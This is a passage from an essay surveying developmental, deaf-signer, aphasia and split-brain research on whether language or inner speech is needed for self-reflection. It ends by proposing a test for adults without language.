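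Another finding, however, seems to suggest that young infants do not yet see consciously. In adults, a second image can hide an earlier one, perhaps by interrupting feedback within the visual areas of the brain. Passos-Ferreira describes research in which infants younger than six or seven months did not show this effect. Recurrent processing theory holds that conscious vision needs such feedback, which these infants may lack. But if they can detect objects that adults miss, they might be seeing them consciously without the feedback, in which case the theory is wrong.

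Recent work has not settled when consciousness begins. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) notes that the connections between thalamus and cortex, which many researchers consider essential, form around week 25 of pregnancy. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) argues instead that consciousness begins with feelings such as hunger and pain, which depend on the upper brainstem. Higher-order theories that require a mature prefrontal cortex imply a much later start.

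In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned 247 people registered for two consciousness conferences. Three quarters said newborns are conscious and 9 percent said they are not. Only 6 percent thought consciousness begins later than about six months after birth, so few of them would accept Macphail's suggestion that infants feel nothing until language helps them form a self. About half thought self-consciousness begins after six months, but the survey did not define the term, so they may have meant different things by it. Only about a fifth of those registered replied, and their opinions are not evidence about infants. Still, the main disputes concern the brain, and hardly anyone thinks that feeling pain requires language.

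### Infants who ask for help

Infants also monitor their own choices before they can talk about them. In one experiment in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016), a face appeared briefly on one side of a screen, and infants looked to one side and waited for it to return. When the face had been easy enough to see, they waited longer after looking to the correct side. Their brains also produced a signal that follows mistakes in adults. This suggests that one-year-olds have some measure of how likely they are to be right, though adults can produce the same signal without noticing their mistake.

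*Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) adapted Hampton's monkey memory test for 20-month-old infants. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box. On some trials a curtain hid the boxes while the experimenter placed the toy, so the infant could not know where it was. Half of the 80 infants had learned that they could look to a parent for help. The other infants' parents did not respond.

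Infants who could ask for help pointed to the correct box 66 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those who could not. They gave about as many correct answers as the other infants but fewer wrong ones, whereas greater motivation alone should have led to more correct answers. Those who asked for help did so more often after longer delays and when they had not seen the toy hidden.

Infants in the other group also looked at their parents occasionally, but no more often on difficult trials. This suggests that infants don't just turn to a parent when they cannot think of an answer. There were at most two trials at each level of difficulty, so the infants had little chance to learn which ones to avoid. Carruthers could still explain the infants' choices as he explains the monkeys', by what they expect to gain from each option.

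Twenty-month-olds know some words, but children generally start talking about mental states only in their third year, so this kind of monitoring comes before the words for it. Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did, and they tended to have smaller vocabularies than the others. That difference could be due to chance, and children who knew fewer words may also have understood the task less well.

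### Mirrors and the word "me"

In Western countries, most toddlers first pass the mirror test between 18 and 24 months, when many are also starting to say "me" and "mine".

Michael Lewis and Douglas Ramsay (2004) followed 66 children at 15, 18 and 21 months. Children who recognised themselves in a mirror used more personal pronouns and played more advanced games of pretend. Using pronouns might have helped them form an idea of themselves, or having that idea might have helped them use pronouns. The connection with pretend play suggests that a general improvement in the ability to relate two representations could explain all three results. A child who uses a banana as a telephone has to represent one object in two ways, and a child at a mirror has to connect the face in the glass with their own.

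Chimpanzees pass the mirror test without pronouns, so pronouns are not necessary for passing, and they are not sufficient either. Tanya Broesch and colleagues (2011) tested 82 children in rural Kenya aged 18 months to six years, and only two passed, although the older ones could refer to themselves in their own language. Many of the children stood still and stared at their reflection, perhaps because they did not know what the unfamiliar adult expected. Children in Fiji, Peru, Grenada and Saint Lucia also passed less often than children in the United States and Canada.

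Lack of practice with mirrors does not seem to explain all such differences. Beatrice Priel and Scania de Schonen (1986) found that children from a nomadic Bedouin community without mirrors passed at about the same ages as children who had them. Results may also depend on the kind of self-knowledge a test measures. Josephine Ross and colleagues (2017) compared toddlers in Scotland, Turkey and Zambia. Scottish children did best with the mirror, but Zambian children did better than Scottish ones on a task that required them to realise their own body was in the way. As with animals, failing the mirror test is therefore poor evidence that a child lacks an idea of themselves.

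### Zelazo's card game

The psychologist Philip Zelazo has proposed a more direct role for language, as one part of a self-referring loop. In his model, a baby starts with minimal consciousness, a simple awareness of what is happening now. The brain can then feed the content of an experience back into the process that produced it and combine it with something else, often a label. A one-year-old with a toothache feels the pain, but connecting it with the word "hurt" helps the child keep it in mind after attention has moved on. Each further round allows the child to consider the result of the previous one.

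His best-known test of the model is a card game. The child sorts cards showing red rabbits and blue boats into two boxes, one marked with a blue rabbit and the other with a red boat. In the colour game, red rabbits go in the box marked with the red boat. After several cards, the experimenter announces the shape game, in which red rabbits go in the box marked with the blue rabbit. Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, even though the experimenter repeats the new rules. Most children switch correctly by the age of four or five.

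| Level in the model | Approximate age | What the child can do with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal consciousness | Birth | See a card and react to it |
| Recursive consciousness | About 1 | Connect the picture with a label such as "rabbit" |
| Self-consciousness | About 2 | Use one rule deliberately, such as "red ones go here" |
| First reflective level | About 3 | Hold two rules together: "red here, blue there" |
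| Second reflective level | 4 to 5 | Choose between pairs of rules: "if we are playing shape, rabbits go here" |

Three-year-olds often fail the sorting task even though they can answer the question "Where do the rabbits go in the shape game?" According to Zelazo, they know both pairs of rules but cannot step back and choose one. Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys (2001) pointed out that this question is easier than the sorting because it mentions only the shape. When they asked about a card's colour and shape together, the children answered about as poorly as they sorted.

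The children may also have trouble shifting their attention away from colour. Adele Diamond and colleagues (2005) put the colour on the background of the card instead of on the object, and more three-year-olds managed to switch. The rules were just as complicated as before, so their complexity cannot be the whole explanation.

The evidence on labels is mixed. Natasha Kirkham and colleagues (2003) found that three-year-olds switched more often if they named the relevant feature of each card before sorting it, but later experiments by Ulrich Müller, Zelazo and others did not find this benefit. Even if labels help, sorting cards measures how flexibly a child uses rules, so Zelazo needs independent evidence that children who switch are more conscious of their own thinking, not just better at controlling it.

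### Asking children about their thoughts

Once children can talk, researchers can ask them what they know. If an adult hides one of three toy animals and a child has not seen which one, most children under six claim to know which one it is. In two earlier studies, three-year-olds admitted not knowing in only 22 and 30 percent of such cases.

Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, suspected that the question confused children because the adult asking it already knew the answer. In their version, a partner who needed to know asked the child for help, and a blurry window kept the child from identifying the animal. Three-year-olds admitted not knowing in 81 percent of cases, and almost never did so when they could see clearly. When a solid side replaced the blurry window, the figure was 63 percent. Without the partner it was about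 45 percent, though the effect of the partner was not statistically clear. The five-year-olds, who presumably had larger vocabularies, admitted ignorance less often than the three-year-olds, at 61 percent.

At three, some children can therefore say something true about their own knowledge, much earlier than psychologists had thought. The researchers had told them beforehand that it was fine not to know, which may have helped. The study shows that a poor score on a verbal test may come from the way an adult asks the question. Because these children were already fluent, we cannot tell from this result whether they needed language to recognise their ignorance.

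Recognising a mistaken belief is harder. In an experiment by Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington (1988), children saw a sweet box, guessed that it held sweets, and then found pencils inside. When the experimenters asked the children what they had thought was inside at first, many three-year-olds said "pencils". Most five-year-olds remembered their mistake. This fits Bermúdez's prediction fairly well, because children usually learn sentences such as "I thought it was sweets" before they reliably pass this task. But the task also requires them to remember their earlier guess and ignore what they have just seen.

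The psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues found that preschoolers know even less about the flow of their own thoughts. They showed children a woman sitting quietly and asked whether she was having any thoughts or her mind was empty. Few three-year-olds said she was having thoughts, compared with about half of six- and seven-year-olds and nearly all adults. Preschoolers did know that thinking happens inside a person and is different from talking or seeing, but they seemed to believe that it stops when somebody has nothing to do.

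Flavell's team also asked five-year-olds to think silently about which room they kept their toothbrush in. Soon afterwards, many denied that they had been thinking, and some of those who said they had did not mention a toothbrush or a bathroom. In another experiment, children sat in a special chair and tried to have no thoughts for a short time. Most five-year-olds said they had succeeded, while eight-year-olds were more likely to admit that thoughts had kept coming.

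The five-year-olds may have been right, and had fewer thoughts than adults do. That seems unlikely in the toothbrush experiment, since they could say where the toothbrush was. Some may have used "thinking" only for hard mental work. But they had considerable difficulty even when the experimenters gave them plenty of help, so their use of the word probably doesn't fully explain it.

These results are a problem for the view that ordinary language is enough for self-reflection. Five-year-olds can speak in long sentences and use "think" correctly in conversation, yet many fail to notice a thought they had a few seconds earlier. Vygotsky's followers could answer that the important step is learning to talk silently to oneself. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* reports that children talk aloud to themselves most between the ages of four and seven, after which much of this speech becomes silent. Alderson-Day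 and Fernyhough add in *Inner Speech* that at about seven, children generally begin to remember things by silently repeating words. This timing fits the Vygotskian answer, though many other abilities improve at the same age.

Yudkowsky's guess that an "inner listener" may appear at about age six fits the timing too. But the change in Flavell's experiments is in whether children notice their thoughts. A five-year-old who denies having thought about a toothbrush can still complain of pain.

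### Remembering one's own past

Most adults cannot remember anything that happened to them before about age three or four. Freud thought people repress these memories because they are too emotional. Later psychologists proposed that the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to remember events, is too immature in infancy to store them. If children instead need words to store such memories, this childhood amnesia would be evidence that language creates the sense of a personal past.

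Recent experiments are evidence against the ideas that an infant's hippocampus is too immature to form memories and that memory needs words. In *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants* (2025), Tristan Yates and colleagues scanned awake infants as they looked at new photographs. From about the age of one, if the hippocampus was more active when an infant first saw a photograph, the infant's later gaze was more likely to show signs of recognising it. The study had 26 participants, according to ScienceAlert's *Brain scans confirm babies form memories challenging long held beliefs*, so the exact age is uncertain. Recognising a photograph is also much simpler than remembering the day one saw it.

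Rodents have childhood amnesia too. According to *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting*, their early memories fade quickly until the fourth week of life, when new ones begin to last. Researchers have recovered lost memories with strong reminders or by reactivating the brain cells that stored them. The Transmitter's *Infant memories* (2026) therefore describes childhood amnesia as a failure to retrieve memories, not to form them. Since rodents never learn to talk, language cannot be the only reason that early memories become inaccessible. One suggestion, in Scientific American's *We Make Memories as Babies* (2025), is that the world looks so different to a baby that later experiences no longer bring the memory back. Learning to walk, for example, changes a child's view of a room.

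Language seems to affect which memories children can describe. Gabrielle Simcock and Harlene Hayne (2002) let two- and three-year-olds play with a machine that appeared to shrink toys. Six months or a year later, the children recognised photographs of the toys and could repeat some of the actions. But none of them described the game using words they had learned since playing it, even though their vocabularies had grown a great deal. A later experiment found that some children can apply new words to old memories, so doing this is difficult but not impossible.

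Parents also differ in how they talk about the past. Some mainly test the child's memory ("What did we see at the zoo?"), while others add details and ask how the child felt. Elaine Reese, Catherine Haden and Robyn Fivush (1993) found that children whose mothers elaborated more later gave fuller accounts of past events. This might be because talkative families have talkative children, or because a child who remembers more is easier to have such conversations with. A training study by Reese and Rhiannon Newcombe (2007) makes both explanations less likely. They taught some mothers of toddlers to elaborate, and the children later contributed richer memories to conversations with their mothers. When the children talked with a researcher, the benefit depended on how much self-awareness they had shown at the start of the study.

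An earlier study by Keryn Harley and Reese (1999) also found that mirror recognition and the mother's way of talking each helped to predict how well toddlers talked about past events. Having an idea of oneself and taking part in conversation may therefore contribute separately to this ability. Conversation clearly teaches children to tell their past as a story with reasons and feelings. It is harder to know whether conversation also changes what remembering is like, because the researchers measured what the children said.

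### Separating language from everything else that grows

Nearly all of a child's abilities improve with age, so many of them correlate even if they have no effect on each other. Suppose that, in a group aged two to six, language and self-reflection each correlate at 0.8 with age. Even if neither affects the other, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Comparing children of the same age removes this effect, but some four-year-olds have better working memory than others. If working memory correlates at 0.6 with both language and self-reflection among four-year-olds, those two will correlate at 0.36 without any direct link. Attention could have the same effect.

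The effects of brain growth are even harder to separate from the effects of language. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* describes a pathway that connects areas for hearing and producing speech. In newborns, researchers can detect the branch that reaches areas for movement, but not the one that reaches an important language area at the front of the brain. Both are present by the age of seven, and parts of the pathway may keep maturing into the early teens. Inner speech develops over the same years. The growing pathway may make inner speech possible, but practice with speech may also help the pathway grow.

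Karen Milligan and colleagues (2007) combined 104 studies of children's language and their understanding of false beliefs. In the studies that followed the same children over time, early language predicted later understanding of false beliefs more strongly than early understanding predicted later language. This is some evidence that language helps children understand beliefs, but a third ability could affect language first and the understanding of beliefs later.

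Training studies are a better test because the researchers decide which children get the extra language. Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg (2003) worked with preschoolers who failed false-belief tasks. Some practised sentences that report what someone said, such as "The boy said he kissed Grover", and others practised a different kind of complex sentence. The first group improved on false-belief tasks about as much as children who had practised those tasks, but the second group did not improve. Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello (2003) found that sentences like these helped, as did conversation about objects that looked like something else, but seeing the objects with very little talk did not.

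These are the strongest results for the view that language adds something. They support Bermúdez's claim that certain sentences help people think about mistaken beliefs, but the tasks were mostly verbal and mostly about other people's beliefs. The children who improved may just have learned to follow the questions. Even if the sentences help children acquire an ability sooner, children might still acquire it without them.

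Stacey Espinet, Jacob Anderson and Zelazo (2013) trained reflection in children who had failed the card game, teaching them to pause, notice that a card fitted two games, and think about which rules applied. These children improved more than others who only practised. But the adult taught them in words, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reflection from that of language.

A better experiment would randomly assign children to practise either sentences about their own thoughts or an equally difficult memory game without words. All the children would then take the sweet-box test and a wordless test, such as one of whether they ask for help when they have forgotten where a toy is. If the language group improved only on the sweet-box test, language would matter for judging one's beliefs but not for monitoring one's memory. If both groups improved equally on both tests, general capacity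 would be the better explanation.

Children with delayed language provide a natural comparison. Those with developmental language disorder have lasting trouble with language that deafness or a general intellectual disability does not explain. On average, they do worse on false-belief tasks than other children their age. However, many also have weaker working memory, and the tasks use language. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to match them with other children on memory and use wordless tests. Deaf children who are first exposed to a sign language late are often a clearer case, because their delay comes from a lack of access to language rather than difficulty learning it.

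## What people without language or inner speech can reflect on

Some deaf people reach adulthood without any language, because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. If they can reflect on their own minds, people can acquire that ability without language. Adults who lose language after a stroke learned to reflect while they still had it, so they can show only whether people need language to keep the ability.

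### Ildefonso

Susan Schaller, a sign language interpreter, met Ildefonso in a Los Angeles class for deaf adults in the late 1970s. In *A Man Without Words* (1991), she describes him as a 27-year-old Mexican, deaf from birth, who had never learned a language. At first he copied her signs without realizing that they meant anything. She stopped addressing him and, while he watched, played both a teacher and an imaginary student. After several days he suddenly understood that the sign for "cat" stood for cats and that other things had names too. He demanded the signs for objects around the room and then wept.

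Ildefonso had crossed a border and found work before he knew any words, and he learned to add quickly. Schaller later met some of his friends, deaf adults who also had no language. They mimed events from their lives to one another, so they could recall a shared past and tell it as a story. This fits Benítez-Burraco and Ferretti's suggestion that people can form simple narratives without language.

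It is much less clear whether Ildefonso had reflected on his own thoughts before he learned to sign. He told Schaller that he now thought differently and could not remember how he used to think. That may mean that language gave him a new kind of awareness, but he could not say what his earlier thinking had lacked if he could not remember it. Nobody had tested him before he learned to sign, for example by checking whether he knew when he had forgotten something. He also had a deaf brother he could gesture with, so he had not grown up entirely without shared symbols.

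### Helen Keller's two accounts

Helen Keller described her life before language. She lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, and her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand a few months before Keller turned seven. "Before my teacher came to me, I did not know that I am," she wrote in *The World I Live In* (1908). She remembered smells, touches and wants from that time, and running to shut the window when she smelled rain. But she said she had never compared "one mental state with another". Her account is almost exactly what the moderate view predicts: experience without higher-order consciousness.

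Her earlier memoir, *The Story of My Life* (1903), suggests a more thoughtful child. She had invented gestures for many things, and asked for ice cream by pretending to turn the freezer and shivering. Once she locked her mother in the pantry and sat outside laughing as she felt the pounding on the door. She noticed that other people used their mouths to talk, moved her own lips without result, and became furious. After kicking her nurse, she felt something "akin to regret". Yet she also writes there that she first felt repentance and sorrow on the day she understood the word "water", when she remembered a doll she had just smashed.

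Keller wrote both books as an adult, using ideas such as will and intellect that she had learned through language. She may have reflected briefly as a child and been unable to recall it later, much as the children in Simcock and Hayne's experiment remembered a game but did not describe it in words they had learned since. Even if her memory was accurate, she lacked sight and hearing as well as language, and she was only six. Many hearing children of about that age talk fluently but fail to notice their own thoughts.

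### Nicaraguan signers who lacked words for thinking

Researchers have tested deaf adults in Nicaragua directly. Before the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans knew few other deaf people and used gestures they had worked out with their families. When a new school in Managua brought deaf children together, the pupils combined their gestures into a sign language. Children who arrived from the mid-1980s onwards made it much richer, but the first pupils had grown up with an early version that had few signs for thinking and knowing.

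Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave both groups a false-belief task that required very little language. Pictures showed somebody moving a toy while its owner was away, and signers passed if they completed the story with the picture of the owner looking in the old place. The researchers also asked them to describe short videos and counted their signs for mental states. The older signers, mostly in their twenties, used few such signs and generally failed the task. The younger signers used more and did much better. Two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs had improved.

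These adults had spent decades among other people, yet they failed a task that most hearing five-year-olds pass, which is strong evidence that ordinary intelligence and social experience are not always enough to pass it. Brain growth cannot easily explain the later improvement, because the signers were already adults. But the groups were very small. New signs also bring new conversations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the signs from that of talking to more people. Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola (2017) found that deaf Nicaraguan adults who had only their own home gestures also failed to understand false beliefs, even though they could watch other people interact.

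Grammar alone does not seem to produce this understanding. In *Mind over grammar* (2001), Michael Siegal and colleagues point to deaf children who know grammar but still have trouble reasoning about beliefs. Many of them have missed conversations about what people think and want, which are hard to have with parents who sign poorly. The sentences about thoughts that Bermúdez discusses may therefore help mainly because people use them to talk about minds.

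All these tasks concern someone else's mistaken belief. An adult who fails them might still realise that their own belief about where the toy was had been wrong. Both abilities probably rely on the same concept of belief, but the Nicaraguan studies did not test whether people can recognise their own mistaken beliefs, which matters most for self-reflection.

### People who lose grammar

Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) studied a man, S.A., who had severe aphasia after damage to the left side of his brain. He still knew many single words but could not understand or produce spoken or written sentences. Even so, he could work out what had caused an event, and he passed false-belief tests. In one kind of test, he saw that a container held something unexpected and had to indicate what someone who had not looked inside would think it held.

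A defender of Bermúdez could ask whether S.A. could still handle the kind of sentence that matters, with one clause inside another, such as "she thinks it holds pills". Ian Apperly and colleagues tested this in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* (2006) with another patient, P.H., who had also lost most of his grammar. P.H. had trouble with these sentences but performed almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tasks, and he could also judge what one person believed about another person's belief. Although practice with such sentences had helped preschoolers pass false-belief tests in Hale and Tager-Flusberg's experiment, P.H.'s results show that an adult who has trouble with them can still pass the tests.

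If P.H. did not think about beliefs in sentences, those thoughts must have taken some other form. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, takes cases of severe aphasia as evidence that the brain has an internal code, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed. Bermúdez denied that people are conscious of such a code, so he could say that P.H. predicted what others would do without consciously examining their beliefs. That is possible, but it would be a large concession, because it means people can think correctly about thoughts without language.

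*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that if a kind of thinking requires language, people with severe aphasia should be unable to do it, and the brain's language areas should be active whenever healthy people do it. Neither prediction has held for any kind of thinking that researchers have tested. Some people with severe aphasia can do mathematics, plan, reason logically, find their way around and understand what someone else believes. In healthy people, the language areas respond to speech, writing and signing, but not to arithmetic. Difficult problems activate a separate brain network, and thinking about other minds activates another.

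Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language "only reflects" the sophistication of human thought and does not produce it. Their evidence for adults is very good, but they are more cautious about children, and call the evidence on whether language helps thinking to develop "complex and controversial". The abilities they list also don't include self-reflection. A patient who can solve equations and understand that a friend is mistaken may never have been tested on noticing their own mistakes.

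In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull replies that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. His arguments, which draw on aesthetics and a theory of grammar, do not explain how S.A. and P.H. could still reason about beliefs when they could hardly use grammar.

People who struggle to talk because of aphasia may still think in words. In a pilot study, *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants said they used inner speech often. One man reported seeing words as if on a teleprompter, without always hearing or saying them. S.A. and P.H. are less likely to have relied on silent sentences, because they had trouble understanding sentences as well as producing them.

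### Jill Bolte Taylor's stroke

The psychologist Alain Morin thinks people need inner speech for much of their self-awareness, and his best-known example is Jill Bolte Taylor. In December 1996, when she was a 37-year-old neuroanatomist at Harvard, abnormal blood vessels in the left side of her brain bled and her inner voice fell silent (Kross, 2021, *What A Neuroanatomist Gained From Briefly Losing Her Inner Voice*). She described the experience ten years later in *My Stroke of Insight*.

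In *Self-awareness deficits following loss of inner speech*, Morin (2009) concluded from Jill Bolte Taylor's book about her stroke that losing inner speech had damaged Taylor's self-awareness as a whole. Taylor no longer felt where her body ended or that she was a separate person. She had trouble recalling her own life and lost emotions such as embarrassment.

Robert Mitchell disagreed in *Self-awareness without inner speech* (2009). He thought Taylor had lost some parts of self-awareness but kept others, and that her book describes self-awareness continuing without inner speech. He also found parts of her account confusing.

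Mitchell's reading seems more convincing, partly because dogs and babies can tell their own bodies from their surroundings without inner speech. If Taylor could no longer do this, the bleeding had probably disturbed other systems in her brain, which could also explain her trouble with memory and emotion. And if she noticed at the time that her inner voice had stopped, she was aware of a change in her own mind without it. But she may have worked this out only afterwards, and it is impossible to tell which happened from a memoir written after years of recovery.

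Other patients' accounts have the same limits. A woman in Nautilus' *What Happens When You Can't Talk to Yourself* lost her inner monologue for several months after developing global aphasia, a severe loss of the ability to speak and understand language. When she later spoke to the reporter, her grammar was still badly impaired, but she could reflect on her life enough to ask what had become of her thirties. She had recovered many words by then, however.

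Morin also cites studies of people without brain damage, in which those who report more inner speech also report more self-awareness. But *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020), which Morin co-wrote, explains that researchers usually measure self-awareness with questionnaires, by asking people to describe themselves, or by counting words such as "I" and "me". People who often put their thoughts into words may do well on these measures even if they are no more self-aware than anyone else.

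His evidence from brain scans has a similar weakness. In *Self-awareness and the left inferior frontal gyrus*, Morin and Michaud (2007) reviewed 59 studies in which people thought about their traits, emotions or memories, or recognised themselves. Nearly 60 percent of the studies found activity in a left frontal area that people use for inner speech. But activity there does not prove that the participants were talking to themselves. Hurlburt and colleagues also found no clear change in a speech-production region during spontaneous inner speech.

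Morin's considered position is milder than his reading of Taylor. In comments reproduced on *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*, he accepts that self-awareness may be possible without language, and doubts that anyone needs words to recognise their own face on a screen. If inner speech is only one important tool for self-reflection, then P.H. and people like him are consistent with his theory. But Taylor's stroke no longer strongly supports it, because under that theory she could have remained self-aware without inner speech.

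### The two halves of P.S.

Taylor lost speech because one hemisphere of her brain stopped working normally. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the fibres that connect the two hemispheres, usually to treat epilepsy. In most of these patients, only the left hemisphere can speak. The right hemisphere receives what appears on the left of the visual field and mainly controls the left hand, so if it understands words, researchers can question it separately.

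Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Michael Gazzaniga (1977) questioned the right hemisphere of P.S., a teenage boy with a split brain. An experimenter asked each question aloud but left out the key words, which appeared only on the left of a screen. P.S. answered by arranging letters with his left hand. His right hemisphere spelled his name, "Paul", and gave his mood as "good". Asked what job he wanted, it spelled "automobile race", though his left hemisphere had said that he wanted to be a draftsman.

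P.S.'s right hemisphere could not speak, but it seemed to know who he was, how he felt and what he wanted. So answering questions about oneself does not require speech. But his right hemisphere could read and spell, so his case does not show reflection without language. This ability was rare among split-brain patients and may have resulted from damage to the left side of his brain in early childhood. Gazzaniga and LeDoux took the rarity as evidence for their view that language makes consciousness possible. Churchland criticised this. A right hemisphere without language could not have answered the questions even if it had known just as much about itself.

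Roger Sperry, Eran Zaidel and Dahlia Zaidel (1979) used a test that did not require spelling. They showed photographs to the right hemispheres of two other patients, who could point and signal approval or disapproval with a thumb. These right hemispheres understood some words but could say almost nothing. Both patients picked out pictures of themselves and of people they knew, and reacted with suitable emotion. The results show self-recognition and feeling, but neither requires thinking about a thought.

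Another experiment with P.S. shows that fluent language can also produce false beliefs about oneself. Researchers showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. From a set of pictures, he then chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When the researchers asked why, he said that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. He gave this reason at once, although his left hemisphere had no access to the snowy scene that had led his left hand to the shovel. People's accounts of their own minds are therefore not always based on introspection. Carruthers and Williams pointed out that people with undivided brains also misjudge the causes of their actions.

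### People who report little inner speech

It may be possible to study people who have language but seldom talk to themselves. *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space* describes research in which people carry a beeper and note what was in their minds just before it sounded. Inner speech occurs in about 26 percent of these moments on average, but the share ranges from almost none in some people to nearly all in others. People also report feelings, mental pictures and what psychologists call unsymbolised thinking, a definite thought experienced without words or images. One participant, for example, was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck.

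In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) coined "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech and tested its consequences. They recruited, from a pool of more than a thousand, 47 adults who scored high on a questionnaire about inner speech and 46 who scored low. Each participant did four kinds of task.

| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Reliable difference? |
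|---|---|---|---|
| Recall five dissimilar words in order | 4.2 words | 3.7 words | Yes |
| Recall five words that sound alike, in order | 3.4 words | 3.0 words | Yes |
| Recognise that the names of two pictures rhyme, with similar spelling | 92% correct | 84% correct | Yes |
| The same, with different spelling | 84% correct | 78% correct | Yes |
| Alternate between adding and subtracting 3 without a reminder | 95% correct | 93% correct | No |
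| Judge whether silhouettes of cats and dogs match | 96% correct | 95% correct | No |

People with less inner speech were worse at holding the sounds of words in mind, though they judged rhymes about as quickly as the others. The differences in memory and rhyming disappeared among those who said they had talked aloud during the task. This suggests people with less inner speech could use words well but did not usually do so silently.

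The results for adding and subtracting are more relevant to Vygotsky's theory, because people often keep track of what to do next by saying it to themselves. Those with little inner speech did about as well as the others. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some of them used other reminders, such as tapping the index finger for one task and the middle finger for the other. Words may be only one way people control their own behaviour. However, the groups were large enough to detect only fairly big differences, so the study could have missed a small disadvantage.

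None of the four tasks measured self-reflection. The closest evidence comes from a questionnaire, in which people with less inner speech reported replaying past conversations or rehearsing future ones much less often. Someone who replays an argument in words is reflecting on what they said, but a person can also remember an argument as a picture or a feeling and regret it. The questions about conversations would probably miss this.

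Skipper's model predicts that people with little or no inner speech are less aware of their own minds. Morin also expects some deficits, according to Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?*, but allows that these people may find ways to compensate. Researchers could test this by giving people with high and low inner speech a visual memory test and having them rate their confidence after each answer. If both groups' ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well, inner speech would matter little for judging one's memory. In a harder test, participants would have to notice when their minds had wandered, as in the experiment in which people repeated "a-b-c" aloud.

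Even a clear result would not show what happens without any inner speech, because many people in the low group reported having some, and others may talk to themselves without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science considers it likely that some people have none but says current methods probably cannot identify them. All of these people also grew up with language, so they could have learned to reflect through conversation even if they now think mostly without words.

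### Learning to reflect and continuing to do so

The studies of deaf adults suggest that people usually need language, or the conversations it makes possible, to develop a full understanding of mistaken beliefs. The studies of aphasia show that adults can keep this understanding after losing most of their grammar. These findings are compatible. Beliefs are invisible, so words such as "think" and "wrong" may help a child notice that beliefs exist and that people act on them. Once the child has the concept, parts of the brain that don't handle language can use it, which is consistent with Dennett's theory.

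In their review, Aubinet and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the second half of this account. First, about 20 to 25 percent of people with damage to the left hemisphere have anosognosia, a lack of awareness of their own impairment. Some do not know they have a problem, some do not notice their errors as they make them, and some cannot foresee that they will make an error. Second, when people who had recovered enough to write described their aphasia, those whose inner speech had been impaired called that impairment the key feature of their aphasia and said it had affected their sense of self.

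Neither finding shows that losing language ends self-reflection. If a quarter of these patients are unaware of their impairment, most are aware of it. The review describes one study in which people with aphasia who misjudged their ability to name things were also worse at understanding single words and sorting them by meaning. They may therefore have difficulty with meaning in general, which thinking about oneself also requires. Brain damage can also spread across neighbouring areas with different functions. A patient like P.H., who loses one ability and keeps another, is better evidence of whether one ability depends on another than a group of patients who have lost several at once.

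The written accounts deserve more weight as evidence of how reflection feels. Someone who has always used words to work out their feelings may find this much harder without language, even if the basic ability remains. Aubinet and colleagues similarly see language and consciousness in general as influencing each other. They suggest that asking whether one is necessary or sufficient for the other is too simple, because several factors may each contribute.

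Reliance on verbal report is a problem in all these cases too. According to the review, doctors often judge whether a patient has woken from a coma by whether the patient follows spoken commands. Somebody who cannot understand the command may look unaware. The same could happen in studies of reflection. Picture tests avoid part of this problem, but an experimenter still has to explain the task, and deaf adults without a shared language may fail because they have misunderstood it. Better understanding of the task could partly explain the improvement in Nicaragua, although the older signers needed very little language to follow the picture stories.

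No published test has given people without language the kinds of task that researchers have given monkeys and toddlers. Deaf adults who use only home gestures could take Hampton's memory test, in which a monkey could decline a question it expected to get wrong. They would learn the rules by trial and reward, as the monkeys did, so nobody would have to explain them. The same adults could then guess what is in a sweet box, find pencils inside, and choose a picture of what they had expected. If they declined the memory questions they would have got wrong but kept choosing the picture of pencils, they would resemble the 20-month-olds who asked for help and the three-year-olds who forgot their mistaken guess. Language would then seem necessary for recognising one's own false beliefs, but not for knowing when one has forgotten something. If they passed the memory test and also chose the picture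 of sweets, that would be strong evidence against Bermúdez's claim.
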